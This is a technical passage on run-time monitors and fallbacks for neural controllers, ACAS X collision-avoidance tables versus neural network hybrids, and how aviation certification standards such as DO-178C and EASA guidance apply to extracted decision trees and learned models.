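A faulty **shared sensor** can make the network, the monitor and the fallback all fail at once. Suppose the position sensor on the line is stuck at 3.03. The network moves +1 at every step, and the monitor accepts each move because it predicts a position of 4.03, so the machine hits the wall. Switching to the tree wouldn't help, since the tree also moves +1 at 3.03.

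A second sensor of the same type may fail for the same reason as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about redundancy in general, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor so that they share fewer faults. For example, if a car's network relies on cameras, its monitor could measure distances with radar. Simple plausibility checks also help. A machine that moves by 1 at every step, for instance, should never report the same position twice in a row.

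To handle ordinary measurement errors, the monitor can check every state consistent with the reading. The fallback's proof must allow for the same errors, or its invariant set will be wrong.

**Switching too late** is the typical mistake of a monitor that blocks an action only when the next state would be unsafe. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, compares it to trying to prevent a crash by braking just before the car hits the wall. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* makes the same objection, noting that a car that hasn't hit anything yet may already be going too fast for braking to help.

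The car in the earlier braking example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. It covers 2 metres in a control step of 0.1 seconds. A monitor that checks only for a collision in the next step would intervene about 2 metres from the wall. One that checks the invariant set would intervene when the car is less than 27 metres away, because 25 metres must remain after the next step. If the monitor's calculation delays braking by another 0.1 seconds, the limit has to be 29 metres. Black-box Simplex handles late calculations differently, by having a checked plan ready in advance.

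Control can oscillate between the network and the program when the network repeats its mistake as soon as it gets control back. Zhu and colleagues saw this in the platoon of eight cars, where the program often had to correct the network several steps in a row. This doesn't affect safety in the model, but frequent switching can wear out brakes and motors or make a ride uncomfortable.

The usual defence is a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues propose two such conditions. The software can simulate the network for several steps and return control only if the monitor would accept all of the network's actions, or it can wait until the machine is a set distance inside the boundary. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover must be at least 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle to be recoverable, but the fallback keeps control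 until that distance is at least 0.81 metres. This rules out another takeover for at least the next four steps.

The fallback has to be able to reach a state that satisfies the return condition. If the software on the line returned control to the network only at positions below 3, a network that lost control at 5.03 would never regain it, because the tree alternates between 4.03 and 5.03.

Factory control systems use a similar defence, a minimum time between switches. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) reports that this minimum is usually unnecessary if the inactive controller's internal memory tracks the action in use, so that the controller can take over smoothly. In a Simplex design, a minimum time is safe only for the fallback, because forcing the network to stay in control for several steps would switch off the protection when the machine may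 need it.

A fallback that is too cautious may make the network useless, either because its invariant set is small, so the monitor rejects many good actions, or because the fallback performs badly once in control. For the oscillator, Zhu and colleagues found that only 74 per cent of the monitor's interventions prevented an unsafe decision.

A larger invariant set reduces needless interventions but can take more computing time. In the self-driving task, Zhu and colleagues raised the degree of the polynomial from four to eight. Interventions fell by 4 per cent, but the extra computing time rose from 7 to 27 per cent. For the pendulum, the same change reduced interventions by 24 per cent and added one percentage point of computing time. Because the results differ so much between tasks, it is worth trying several degrees.

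Training can also reduce interventions, depending on the method. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum while a fallback replaced every action that the monitor rejected, and they used only the replacement actions as training data. When tested without the fallback, these networks proposed at least one unrecoverable action in each of 1,000 runs, while networks trained with a penalty for such actions proposed none. Training does little to discourage bad proposals if the network never experiences their consequences, so the fallback in the finished product will have to intervene often.

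A fallback can also protect against one danger while contributing to another. Phan and colleagues tested a simulated artificial pancreas whose fallback switches off the insulin pump. This is the strongest available protection against low blood sugar, since no controller can take back insulin it has already delivered. But it does nothing against high blood sugar, which their safety condition doesn't cover. A car that stops on a motorway has a similar problem. The team has to include every serious hazard in the property it proves. If no fallback can control all of them indefinitely, the product also needs a limit on how long the fallback runs and a person or another system ready to take over.

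## Collision avoidance: a table, a neural network and a hybrid compared

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise aircraft how to avoid each other. Its logic is a large table of scores, and several research groups have trained neural networks to imitate the table using less memory. Although this is the reverse of extraction, the case is still useful for choosing what to ship because researchers have studied the table, the network and a hybrid of the two on closely related tasks.

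The US Federal Aviation Administration led development of ACAS X to succeed the collision-avoidance equipment on large passenger aircraft. One version, ACAS Xa, gives pilots vertical advice, such as climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Another, ACAS Xu, is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns. Both try to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

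### The table

The designers model an encounter as a series of moves, each with an estimated probability. They assign a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an advisory, since needless advice disturbs the pilot. Using dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the encounter, they calculate the expected total penalty for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

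*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes the horizontal table for ACAS Xu. It covers 120 million states, each a combination of the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each state has five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn) and four for a weak or strong turn to either side. The table takes up over 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, puts the memory needed to embed the system at 4 GiB or more. The latest versions of one current flight computer have 512 MB of memory.

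A table can be checked entry by entry, but only against a standard. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) derived one for ACAS Xa. For each advisory, a formula gives the positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near collision. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, assuming perfect measurements, no turns by either aircraft, an intruder at constant speed and a pilot who complies within set limits. They then evaluated the formulas at all 648.6 billion grid points of the table.

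With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the table's advisory was safe or no advisory satisfied its formula at 97.7 per cent of the points. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15.2 billion points, the table's advisory failed although another would have passed. In one counterexample, with a pilot who reacts immediately, the table advised against climbing while the pilot was climbing through the other aircraft's altitude. This put the two aircraft on a collision course, with a near collision about 20 seconds later. A major cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the development team began to improve.

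Many of these counterexamples are false alarms, because the formulas assume that the pilot follows one advisory forever, while ACAS X can change its advice every second. A follow-up, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), also accepted advisories that a later advisory could still correct. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 and 899 million (at most 0.14 per cent of the table), depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

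Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because ACAS X also interpolates between grid points. Suppose that the scores at two neighbouring points are as follows:

| Advisory | First point | Second point | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Descend | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Do not climb | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The system would advise "climb" at the first point and "descend" at the second, but "do not climb" halfway between them. Checking only the two grid points would miss that advisory.

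### The network

Julian and colleagues replaced the ACAS Xu table with a network of about 600,000 parameters, which needs a thousandth of the storage. They first trained the network to minimize the squared error in the advisories' scores, and it reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. The best two scores in a state are often close together, so a small error can reverse their order. When they increased the penalty for errors that make the best advisory look worse or the others look better, the network reproduced 90 to 94 per cent.

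The network still disagreed with the table on 6 to 10 per cent of turns, but outperformed it in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoother decisions, since the table's advice can change abruptly between neighbouring grid cells. Fidelity is therefore a poor measure of performance here, as it is for trees.

Later verification research has mostly used a set of 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues report that the developers of the Reluplex solver used it to prove ten general avoidance properties of early ACAS Xu networks. These properties concern single decisions, not whole encounters.

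Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues came closer to checking whole encounters in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They trained nine networks on VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system inspired by ACAS Xa, and looked for states where a network gives an advisory that no later advisory can correct, although a better one exists. They divided the search into 42,032 small regions and ran Reluplex on each, finding a counterexample in 3,957 (about 9 per cent). The most common fault was an advisory of "clear of conflict" in a state that required action.

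Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because the method enlarges the unsafe regions to give them straight edges. The 9 per cent is a share of regions, and a region counts in full even if only one state in it is bad, so it can't be compared with the table's 0.14 per cent.

Bak and Tran (2022) studied the closed loop directly in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They rounded the states to a grid and worked backward from collisions to find the states that lead to them under the network's advice. The system was unsafe even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that only flies straight. A real system has to handle these easy encounters too. But not all such networks have this fault. Christensen and colleagues cite another study that proved closed-loop avoidance properties for networks trained on VerticalCAS and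 its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS.

### The hybrid

A hybrid keeps the network but overrides it wherever it departs from the table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, build one as follows:

1. Divide the state space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
2. For each box, try to prove that the network gives only advisories that the table also gives somewhere in that box.
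3. If the proof fails, store the box together with the table's entries for it. The stored boxes form the "safety net".
4. In flight, find out whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table's entries, and otherwise run the network.

The team decided in advance where the network may act, so the hybrid doesn't have to predict the next state as a Simplex monitor does.

Damour and colleagues checked 304,000 boxes. A fast tool settled the easy ones in about 15 minutes, and slower solvers took two to three days on the rest. The networks matched the table in about 95 per cent of states, and the stored boxes for the two best designs took up less than 200 kB.

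The 95 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 95 per cent of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict". A program that always gave that answer would do equally well there. Damour and colleagues found that agreement fell at short range, where most advisories are strong turns, so the hybrid needs its stored entries.

The proof in step 2 also allows the network to disagree with the table in some places. If the table gives a left turn at one corner of a box and a right turn at another, the network may output either one at any point in the box. The table gives only one advisory in 87 per cent of the boxes, and the proof establishes exact agreement in those.

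The 304,000 boxes cover only one value of the time variable and one speed for each aircraft. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, but acknowledge that a finished safety net would have to cover every situation. The full state space has about 36.8 billion boxes. If solving time grew in proportion, the slower solvers would need more than 600 years on the same equipment, though the work could be split across many computers.

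Christensen and colleagues avoid the solvers by checking points instead of boxes. They run each network at every grid point of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, compare its advisory with the table's, and store every point where the two differ. In flight, the software rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and runs the network only if that point isn't among the stored exceptions.

| | Damour and colleagues | Christensen and colleagues, horizontal | Christensen and colleagues, vertical |
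|---|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 304,000 boxes | 2.2 million points | 36.5 million points |
| Network agrees with table | 95.4–95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 122–218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 39–162 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 122–218 MB | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The network sizes in the first column come from Christensen and colleagues and are probably too high. Damour and colleagues likewise give 150 MB for the 45 earlier networks, but *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes each network as having six hidden layers of 50 units. That makes about 600,000 parameters across all 45, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) also gives 2.4 MB, and a later presentation by Pagetti (2023), who helped design the first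 hybrid, gives 3 MB.

### What "100 per cent correct" means

Christensen and colleagues say that their hybrid guarantees 100 per cent correct outputs across the discretized input space. The method justifies this claim at the grid points, and because the software rounds every state to a grid point before using it, the network never receives an unchecked input. The check is quick enough to repeat on the flight computer, where numerical rounding might change a close decision. At the speeds measured on a workstation, it would take less than half an hour for both systems.

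But the aircraft is rarely at a grid point. The horizontal grid has a direction every 9 degrees, so rounding can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 9,000 feet away, that is a shift of about 700 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near collision. The correct advisory for the rounded state may differ from the correct one for the real state, and the guarantee doesn't cover this difference. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave a guarantee for continuous regions to future work.

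The hybrid also discards the scores and keeps only the winning advisory. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu needs the scores because its sensors are imperfect, so it averages them over several possible states, weighted by likelihood. If "clear of conflict" is better by 1 point in a state with a probability of 80 per cent, and a left turn is better by 100 points in a state with a probability of 20 per cent, the averaged scores favour the turn by 19.2 points. A program that has only the winning advisory for each state would probably choose "clear of conflict".

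Both systems are much smaller than the real ones. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per network, instead of 53,792. They say their results demonstrate a method and warn against reading the sizes as estimates for a certified product.

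Even complete agreement with the table would not make the hybrid safe, because the table can be wrong. If the table advises against climbing when the pilot needs to climb, a perfect copy does the same. The hybrid may even remove improvements, since the network that Julian and colleagues trained disagreed with the table and did better in simulation. The argument for matching the table is regulatory. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because it belongs to the published standard, so whatever confidence the authorities have in it extends to a product that matches it. They object to the ten properties proved with Reluplex because these have no explicit link to that standard. They also compare the hybrid with the table in simulated encounters, in case their own reasoning contains errors.

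Christensen and colleagues also list the objectives in guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that they believe their method satisfies. One is to establish a limit on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. They argue that this gap is zero because they trained and tested the network on every input it can receive. This argument is reasonable when the inputs are rounded, but they judged for themselves which objectives their method meets, and EASA has not endorsed that assessment.

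### Does the hybrid save memory?

Christensen and colleagues report that the horizontal hybrid is almost a thousand times smaller than a table, but they compare it with the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS X, not with the table of the reduced system. At four bytes per score, the HorizontalCAS table would take about 41 MiB and the VerticalCAS table about 1.2 GiB. The horizontal hybrid is therefore about nine times smaller than the table it replaces, and the vertical hybrid is about six times smaller.

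A plain list of winning advisories would give the same answers as the hybrid and be even smaller. At one byte per grid point, it would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. The vertical hybrid is large because each stored exception takes about 280 bytes, so an error rate of 2.23 per cent adds more than six bytes per grid point. Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact format to reduce that hybrid to about 20 MiB, but storing two advisories per byte would also reduce the plain list to about 17 MiB.

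On a much larger grid the hybrid might do better, because a network doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of points. A team should still try ordinary compression first. Julian and colleagues also reduced their table by merging parts that are nearly identical or mirror images, and they mention earlier work that compressed such tables into decision trees. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* uses diagrams that resemble decision trees but store identical branches only once. With lossless compression, the team has no network to verify and no exceptions to store.

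### When a team can use the same argument

The hybrid is easy to argue for because an accepted table gives the right answer for every input on the grid, and a computer can check all of those inputs. In a presentation for a certification working group, Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for this reason.

Most neural policies have no list of correct actions to compare them with. A network that learned to fly a drone by trial and error, for example, wasn't trained to copy one. A team could use a verified tree as the reference and store every state where the network differs from it. But the resulting hybrid would behave exactly like the tree, so the team could ship the tree instead unless the hybrid took less memory.

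Enumeration also becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Ten values for each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables make a trillion grid points, and at 20 microseconds each, a single processor would need almost eight months to check them. Ten values for each of the 50 input features in Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees would make 10⁵⁰ points. For controllers like these, the safety argument has to rest on a closed-loop proof.

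## What aviation certification requires of the deployed software

To get a controller approved by an aviation authority, a team has to show how it specified, wrote and tested the software that flies, even if it has a closed-loop proof. For conventional software, the usual way to do this is to follow DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

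The amount of evidence depends on the development assurance level (DAL), a grade that reflects the worst effect a failure could have:

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
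| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |

Level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, has no objectives.

Under DO-178C, developers refine system requirements, such as "the drone shall not bank more than 30 degrees", into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code without further information. At levels A to C, they also record links in both directions between these stages, to show that the code implements every requirement and that every piece of code serves a requirement.

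The team writes the tests from the requirements, not from the code. The tests run the compiled program on the target computer or something close to it, so they can also catch errors from rounding and compilation. The team then measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code these tests exercised. Code that no test reached suggests that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose.

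### Sixteen test cases for sixteen leaves

The strictest coverage criterion is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies at DAL A. A condition is a single yes-or-no comparison. A decision can combine several conditions, as in "brake if the obstacle is close and the car is moving". The tests must make every condition and every decision evaluate to both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision by itself. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 test cases.

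In an ordinary decision tree, each test is a decision with only one condition, which always determines the outcome, so MC/DC reduces to taking every branch. A tree with 15 tests has 16 leaves, and each run ends at one leaf, so the team needs 16 cases. The weaker criteria also require 16 cases, even at DAL C, because each leaf contains a statement that sets the action.

The number of test cases needed for full coverage grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The 177-node quadrotor tree of Schilling and colleagues has 89 leaves, and Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree has 4,879. A team that already tests both sides of every threshold to catch rounding errors will take every branch, so it needs no extra cases for coverage. For the tree with 15 thresholds, that means 30 cases in total.

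Full coverage means very little for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can achieve it, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions.

Coverage can be just as uninformative when the tree's thresholds are in a data table and a short loop looks them up, because a few cases will exercise the whole loop, however large the tree. DO-178C has separate objectives for such data, and the team would have to verify every entry. Ensembles have a related problem because each input reaches one leaf in every tree. As few as 16 cases could cover 20 trees with 16 leaves each, while leaving almost all of the possible combinations of leaves untested.

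Even for a single tree, full coverage only shows that the tests ran every branch. The thresholds could all be wrong.

### Thresholds that come from training

Traceability is harder to achieve than coverage. Suppose an extracted tree tests whether a drone's pitch rate is at most 2.37 degrees per second. An assessor will ask which requirement the 2.37 comes from, but a tree-learning algorithm chose it because that value separated the network's recorded decisions well. A team can deal with this in several ways.

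The team can record each threshold as a **derived requirement**, DO-178C's term for a requirement that doesn't trace directly to a higher-level one. DO-178C allows these if the team gives a reason for each one and passes them to the people who assess the system's safety. This is manageable for 15 thresholds. Farooq and Iqbal's five drone trees, with about 1,800 tests each, would need about 9,000 derived requirements, and a new extraction could change most of them.

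Testing also becomes circular if the team copies the requirement from the tree and then tests the code against it, because the test can find a typing error but not a bad threshold. Saying that the algorithm chose the threshold does little to justify it.

Another answer is to **verify the whole tree against the system requirements**, using the closed-loop proof. The thresholds are then justified because together they keep the machine safe. In the line-and-wall example, the tree turns back at 5 and the wall is at 10. The proof would succeed with any threshold up to 9, since a machine that moves forward only from positions below 9 never reaches 10. The team could require the program to move −1 at every position from 9 upward, which traces directly to the wall. They could then record the 5 as a design choice that meets this requirement.

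This becomes difficult with many thresholds, because the safe range for one depends on the others. A tree that always moves −1 would also pass the proof but be useless, so the team needs separate requirements for performance. The team also has to look for leaves that behave strangely without violating the safety property.

The team can also treat extraction as an **unqualified tool whose output it checks completely**. It then makes no claim about the network or the training, just as it wouldn't have to certify an engineer's rough notes. This is a good reason to leave the network out of the safety case, but the team still has to get the requirements for the check from one of the other approaches.

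A more radical option is to treat the training data as the requirements, as Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues do in *Runway Sign Classifier*, a study of a network that recognises airport signs. They reason that the data directly define what the network does. They wrote requirements for the data, covering matters such as weather, time of day and distance from the sign, and tagged each image so that it traces to those requirements.

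This works less well for an extracted tree, whose training data consist of the network's own decisions. If those decisions are requirements, a tree with 97.9 per cent fidelity violates about one in 48 of them. Only a tree that reproduces its data exactly, such as one from dtControl, would comply. dtControl's table of permitted actions also already comes with a proof, so it is a much better requirement than a record of a network's decisions.

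For a small tree, the most convincing certification case probably combines an unqualified extraction tool, a closed-loop proof against the system requirements, and a derived requirement for each threshold, justified by the range of values over which the proof still holds.

### Credit for the proof

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows a team to use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The team must define its notation precisely, justify every assumption and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not.

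The last two conditions would be hard to meet with several of the methods described earlier. A team would have to justify the linear approximation in Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole proof, and Farooq and Iqbal's probabilistic model would be hard to present as sound. Reachability tools are designed to be sound, but the team would have to account for their rounding errors.

A closed-loop proof can show only that the tree, treated as a set of software requirements, satisfies the system requirement. The team also needs evidence that the source code matches the tree, which should be easy to check, and that the executable matches the source code. Whatever it has proved, the team still has to run some tests on the target computer.

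DO-333 also lets a team replace structural coverage with other evidence, which must show, among other things, that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no dead code. A single safety property is not a complete set of requirements, because many different programs could satisfy it. A list of derived requirements, one for each leaf, may be tedious to write, but it is complete in the sense that every possible input reaches exactly one leaf.

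### Qualifying the tools

A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools used to develop and verify the software. A team must qualify a tool if it relies on the tool's output without checking it. The required tool qualification level (TQL) ranges from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For a product at DAL A, the tools for a tree would fall into these groups:

| Tool | What could go wrong | Level at DAL A if nobody checks the output |
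|---|---|---|
| Extraction algorithm | It puts an error into the product | TQL-1 |
| Code generator | It puts an error into the product | TQL-1 |
| Proof tool | It misses an error | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the proof also replaces other work |

Qualifying the training software at TQL-1 would be a huge task, since it would cover the simulator, the reinforcement-learning code and the numerical libraries. Checking the software's output takes much less work, but the team then relies on the proof tool, which someone has to qualify. Most of the tools described earlier are research software, and their developers didn't write the documents that qualification requires.

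A team can reduce this work by choosing a method whose result is easy to check. For example, once Zhu and colleagues' search finds a polynomial for the invariant set, a separate, simpler program can check it, and the team would need to qualify only that program.

Current European thinking about AI tools follows the same principle. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need qualification if its users verify its outputs fully and independently. If they rely on an output without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This supports treating extraction as an unqualified tool, though EASA doesn't discuss this use.

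### The rules being written for machine learning

A team that ships a neural network can't easily follow DO-178C, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. A joint committee of the standards organisations EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on the problem since 2019. Its planned standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, outlines the committee's draft. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only up to DAL C. The model must stop learning before it enters service. The committee has left reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a neural controller, for a second issue.

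In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning with a target of 30 June 2027. A team that needs approval before ED-324 is published can't cite it as a finished standard.

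EASA's own guidance, Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024), sets objectives for "learning assurance", which focuses less on the code and more on the data and the training process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of these objectives. The team must check that its data are complete and correctly labelled, quantify how well the model generalizes to new inputs, and show that converting the trained model into flight software doesn't degrade its behaviour. Christensen and colleagues judged that their collision-avoidance hybrid complied with objectives of this kind.

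Issue 02 mainly covers supervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later update. EASA will initially accept no machine-learning components at DAL A or B. The paper covers only systems that assist people (Level 1) or act under their full oversight (Level 2). A neural autopilot that a pilot supervises and can override would probably be Level 2, but a controller for a drone that flies without human involvement would be Level 3, which the paper does not cover.

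A concept paper can become binding on an individual project, even though it isn't law. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a rule that fills a gap in the certification requirements for a new technology. EASA wrote it after companies proposed to install neural networks in small aeroplanes, and it makes the applicable objectives of the first concept paper mandatory.

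Two more recent documents extend this work:

- **Proposed Issue 03** of the Concept Paper appeared on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, according to the announcement by EASA (2026), which invited comments until 12 August.
- **NPA 2025-07**, a Notice of Proposed Amendment from November 2025, is the first step toward formal rules. EASA presents it as the aviation response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

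The proposed rules appear to be narrower than Proposed Issue 03. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone-industry blog 120magl, says the NPA covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems and excludes, among others, systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in operation. This scope could change before the rules become final.

### Does a frozen tree count as machine learning?

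An extracted tree is produced by a learning algorithm, but the deployed software is a fixed list of comparisons. None of the published texts settles whether to certify it as machine learning or as conventional software. The classification matters because DO-178C goes up to DAL A, while the machine-learning guidance stops at DAL C.

The case for calling it machine learning starts with the definitions. Waller's 2025 presentation for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, defines machine learning as algorithms that perform better as they receive more data. A tree-learning algorithm such as CART fits. The 2022 special condition has a similar definition but adds that the system doesn't need explicitly programmed instructions.

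The special condition and the draft standard are meant to cover frozen networks, even though a frozen network no longer learns and consists entirely of explicit instructions. A team therefore can't exclude its tree on those grounds. The definitions have to refer to how the team produced the model, and on that basis a tree from VIPER is as much a learned model as the network it imitates.

**The argument for treating the tree or program as conventional software** is based on the purpose of the rules. EASA justifies special treatment of learned models by their complexity and opacity, and contrasts them with "rule-based software". SAE International and EUROCAE similarly say that people can't directly understand the design of a learned model and that it doesn't trace to functional needs. A tree with 15 tests is easy to understand, and a team restores the trace by writing and justifying the derived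 requirements. If the authority accepts that extraction is just an unqualified tool, it shouldn't matter where the thresholds came from.

EASA also writes in Issue 02 that rule-based algorithms it has already certified aren't the target, and that it will define a boundary for each AI technique. A newly extracted tree isn't one of those certified algorithms. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about Proposed Issue 03, reports a distinction between knowledge-based AI and traditional programs, whose rules people write by hand and can trace fully. If that account is right, an extracted tree only partly fits the description of a traditional program, because people can trace its rules but didn't write them.

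The two readings have very different consequences:

| | Machine-learning model | Conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Main guidance | EASA's concept papers, later ED-324, with DO-178C for the code | DO-178C, with DO-333 and DO-330 |
| Highest level at present | C | A |
| Evidence about training data | Required | Not required if the team fully checks the tree |
| Reinforcement learning | Not yet covered by finished guidance | Irrelevant to the deployed code |

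The wording of the rules favours the first reading, but the second better fits the reasons behind them, at least for small trees. The case for the second reading weakens as the tree grows, because nobody can review 9,757 nodes the way they can review 15 tests. A tree that large shares much of the opacity that led EASA to write special rules for neural networks.

Even under the first reading, the extraction method matters. VIPER fits its trees by supervised learning, using the network's action in each recorded state as the label. The draft standard might therefore cover such a tree, even though reinforcement learning produced the network. But the standard's data objectives would still apply, and they require correct labels. Here the labels are actions that no one can prove correct, which is why the team needs the tree.

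VESPA, SYMPOL and DiPRL train trees or programs directly by reinforcement learning, so those trees and programs would fall outside Issue 02 and the first issue of ED-324. A tree found by exhaustive search, like the one by Demirović and colleagues, could fall into another category. Waller includes "search and optimisation methods" among logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which EASA first addresses in Proposed Issue 03.

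A team that hopes to use the second reading at DAL A or B should get the authority's written agreement before it builds the product. It would do this through a Certification Review Item in Europe or an Issue Paper in the United States. Both documents record how an applicant will comply when the existing rules don't give a clear answer. The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act raises a similar question for products outside aviation.

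### The FAA's position

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's concept papers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it prefers to apply existing processes, settle new questions project by project, and begin with low-criticality functions. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and will initially approve only learned ones. This distinction is more evidence that freezing a model doesn't make it conventional software.

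The first example is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance at DAL D and recorded it in an approved Issue Paper. The network received no relief for being only one part of a larger system. Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant. The example is also weak evidence about controllers, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

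The FAA also objects that the draft of ED-324 concentrates on the development process and not on the deployed artifact, a concern that bears directly on surrogates. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include the model's error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, its behaviour outside the intended operating conditions, and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs.

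A team that ships a tree can address some of these points precisely. The tree's action changes only at thresholds, so the team can list every place where a small sensor error matters. The team can also determine what the tree does with any input, including inputs outside the intended range.

If the team ships the network instead, the tree's proof does not cover the deployed software, but an extracted tree could still help explain the network to engineers and assessors. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention rule extraction as one technique for meeting EASA's requirement that people can understand a model's outputs.

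### Putting a network behind a monitor

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance for any complex function, including a neural network with a monitor and a verified fallback. The team develops the monitor, the switch and the fallback to the level the hazard requires. The first version, from 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general.

The levels come from ARP4754B, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems. The guidelines allow a lower level for one part if an accident would require errors in two independent parts. With a network behind a monitor, the aircraft is in danger only if the network outputs an unsafe action and the monitor also fails. If the worst outcome is catastrophic, the monitor can be at DAL A and the network as low as C. If it is hazardous, the monitor can be at B and the network as low as D.

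For a catastrophic hazard, the network can only be assigned level C, because the system rules require at least C and the machine-learning guidance allows at most C. The network needs a higher level if it can cause a serious problem by itself, for example by triggering the fallback so often that the crew can't do its job.

The reduction depends on independence, so the team has to show that a single mistake can't affect both the network and its protection. A shared sensor, a shared model of the aircraft or a requirement that both teams misunderstood could invalidate the argument, even if different people wrote the two programs.

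It is also unclear how much of this EASA will accept. Issue 02 rules out any reduction in assurance level for items within an "AI/ML constituent", the group of components containing the learned model and its supporting software. Read literally, this means a team cannot use a monitor inside the group to lower the network's assurance level. A monitor in a separate conventional subsystem might still justify a reduction. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the rule more strictly, and write that a learned component gets no credit simply for being part of a larger system.

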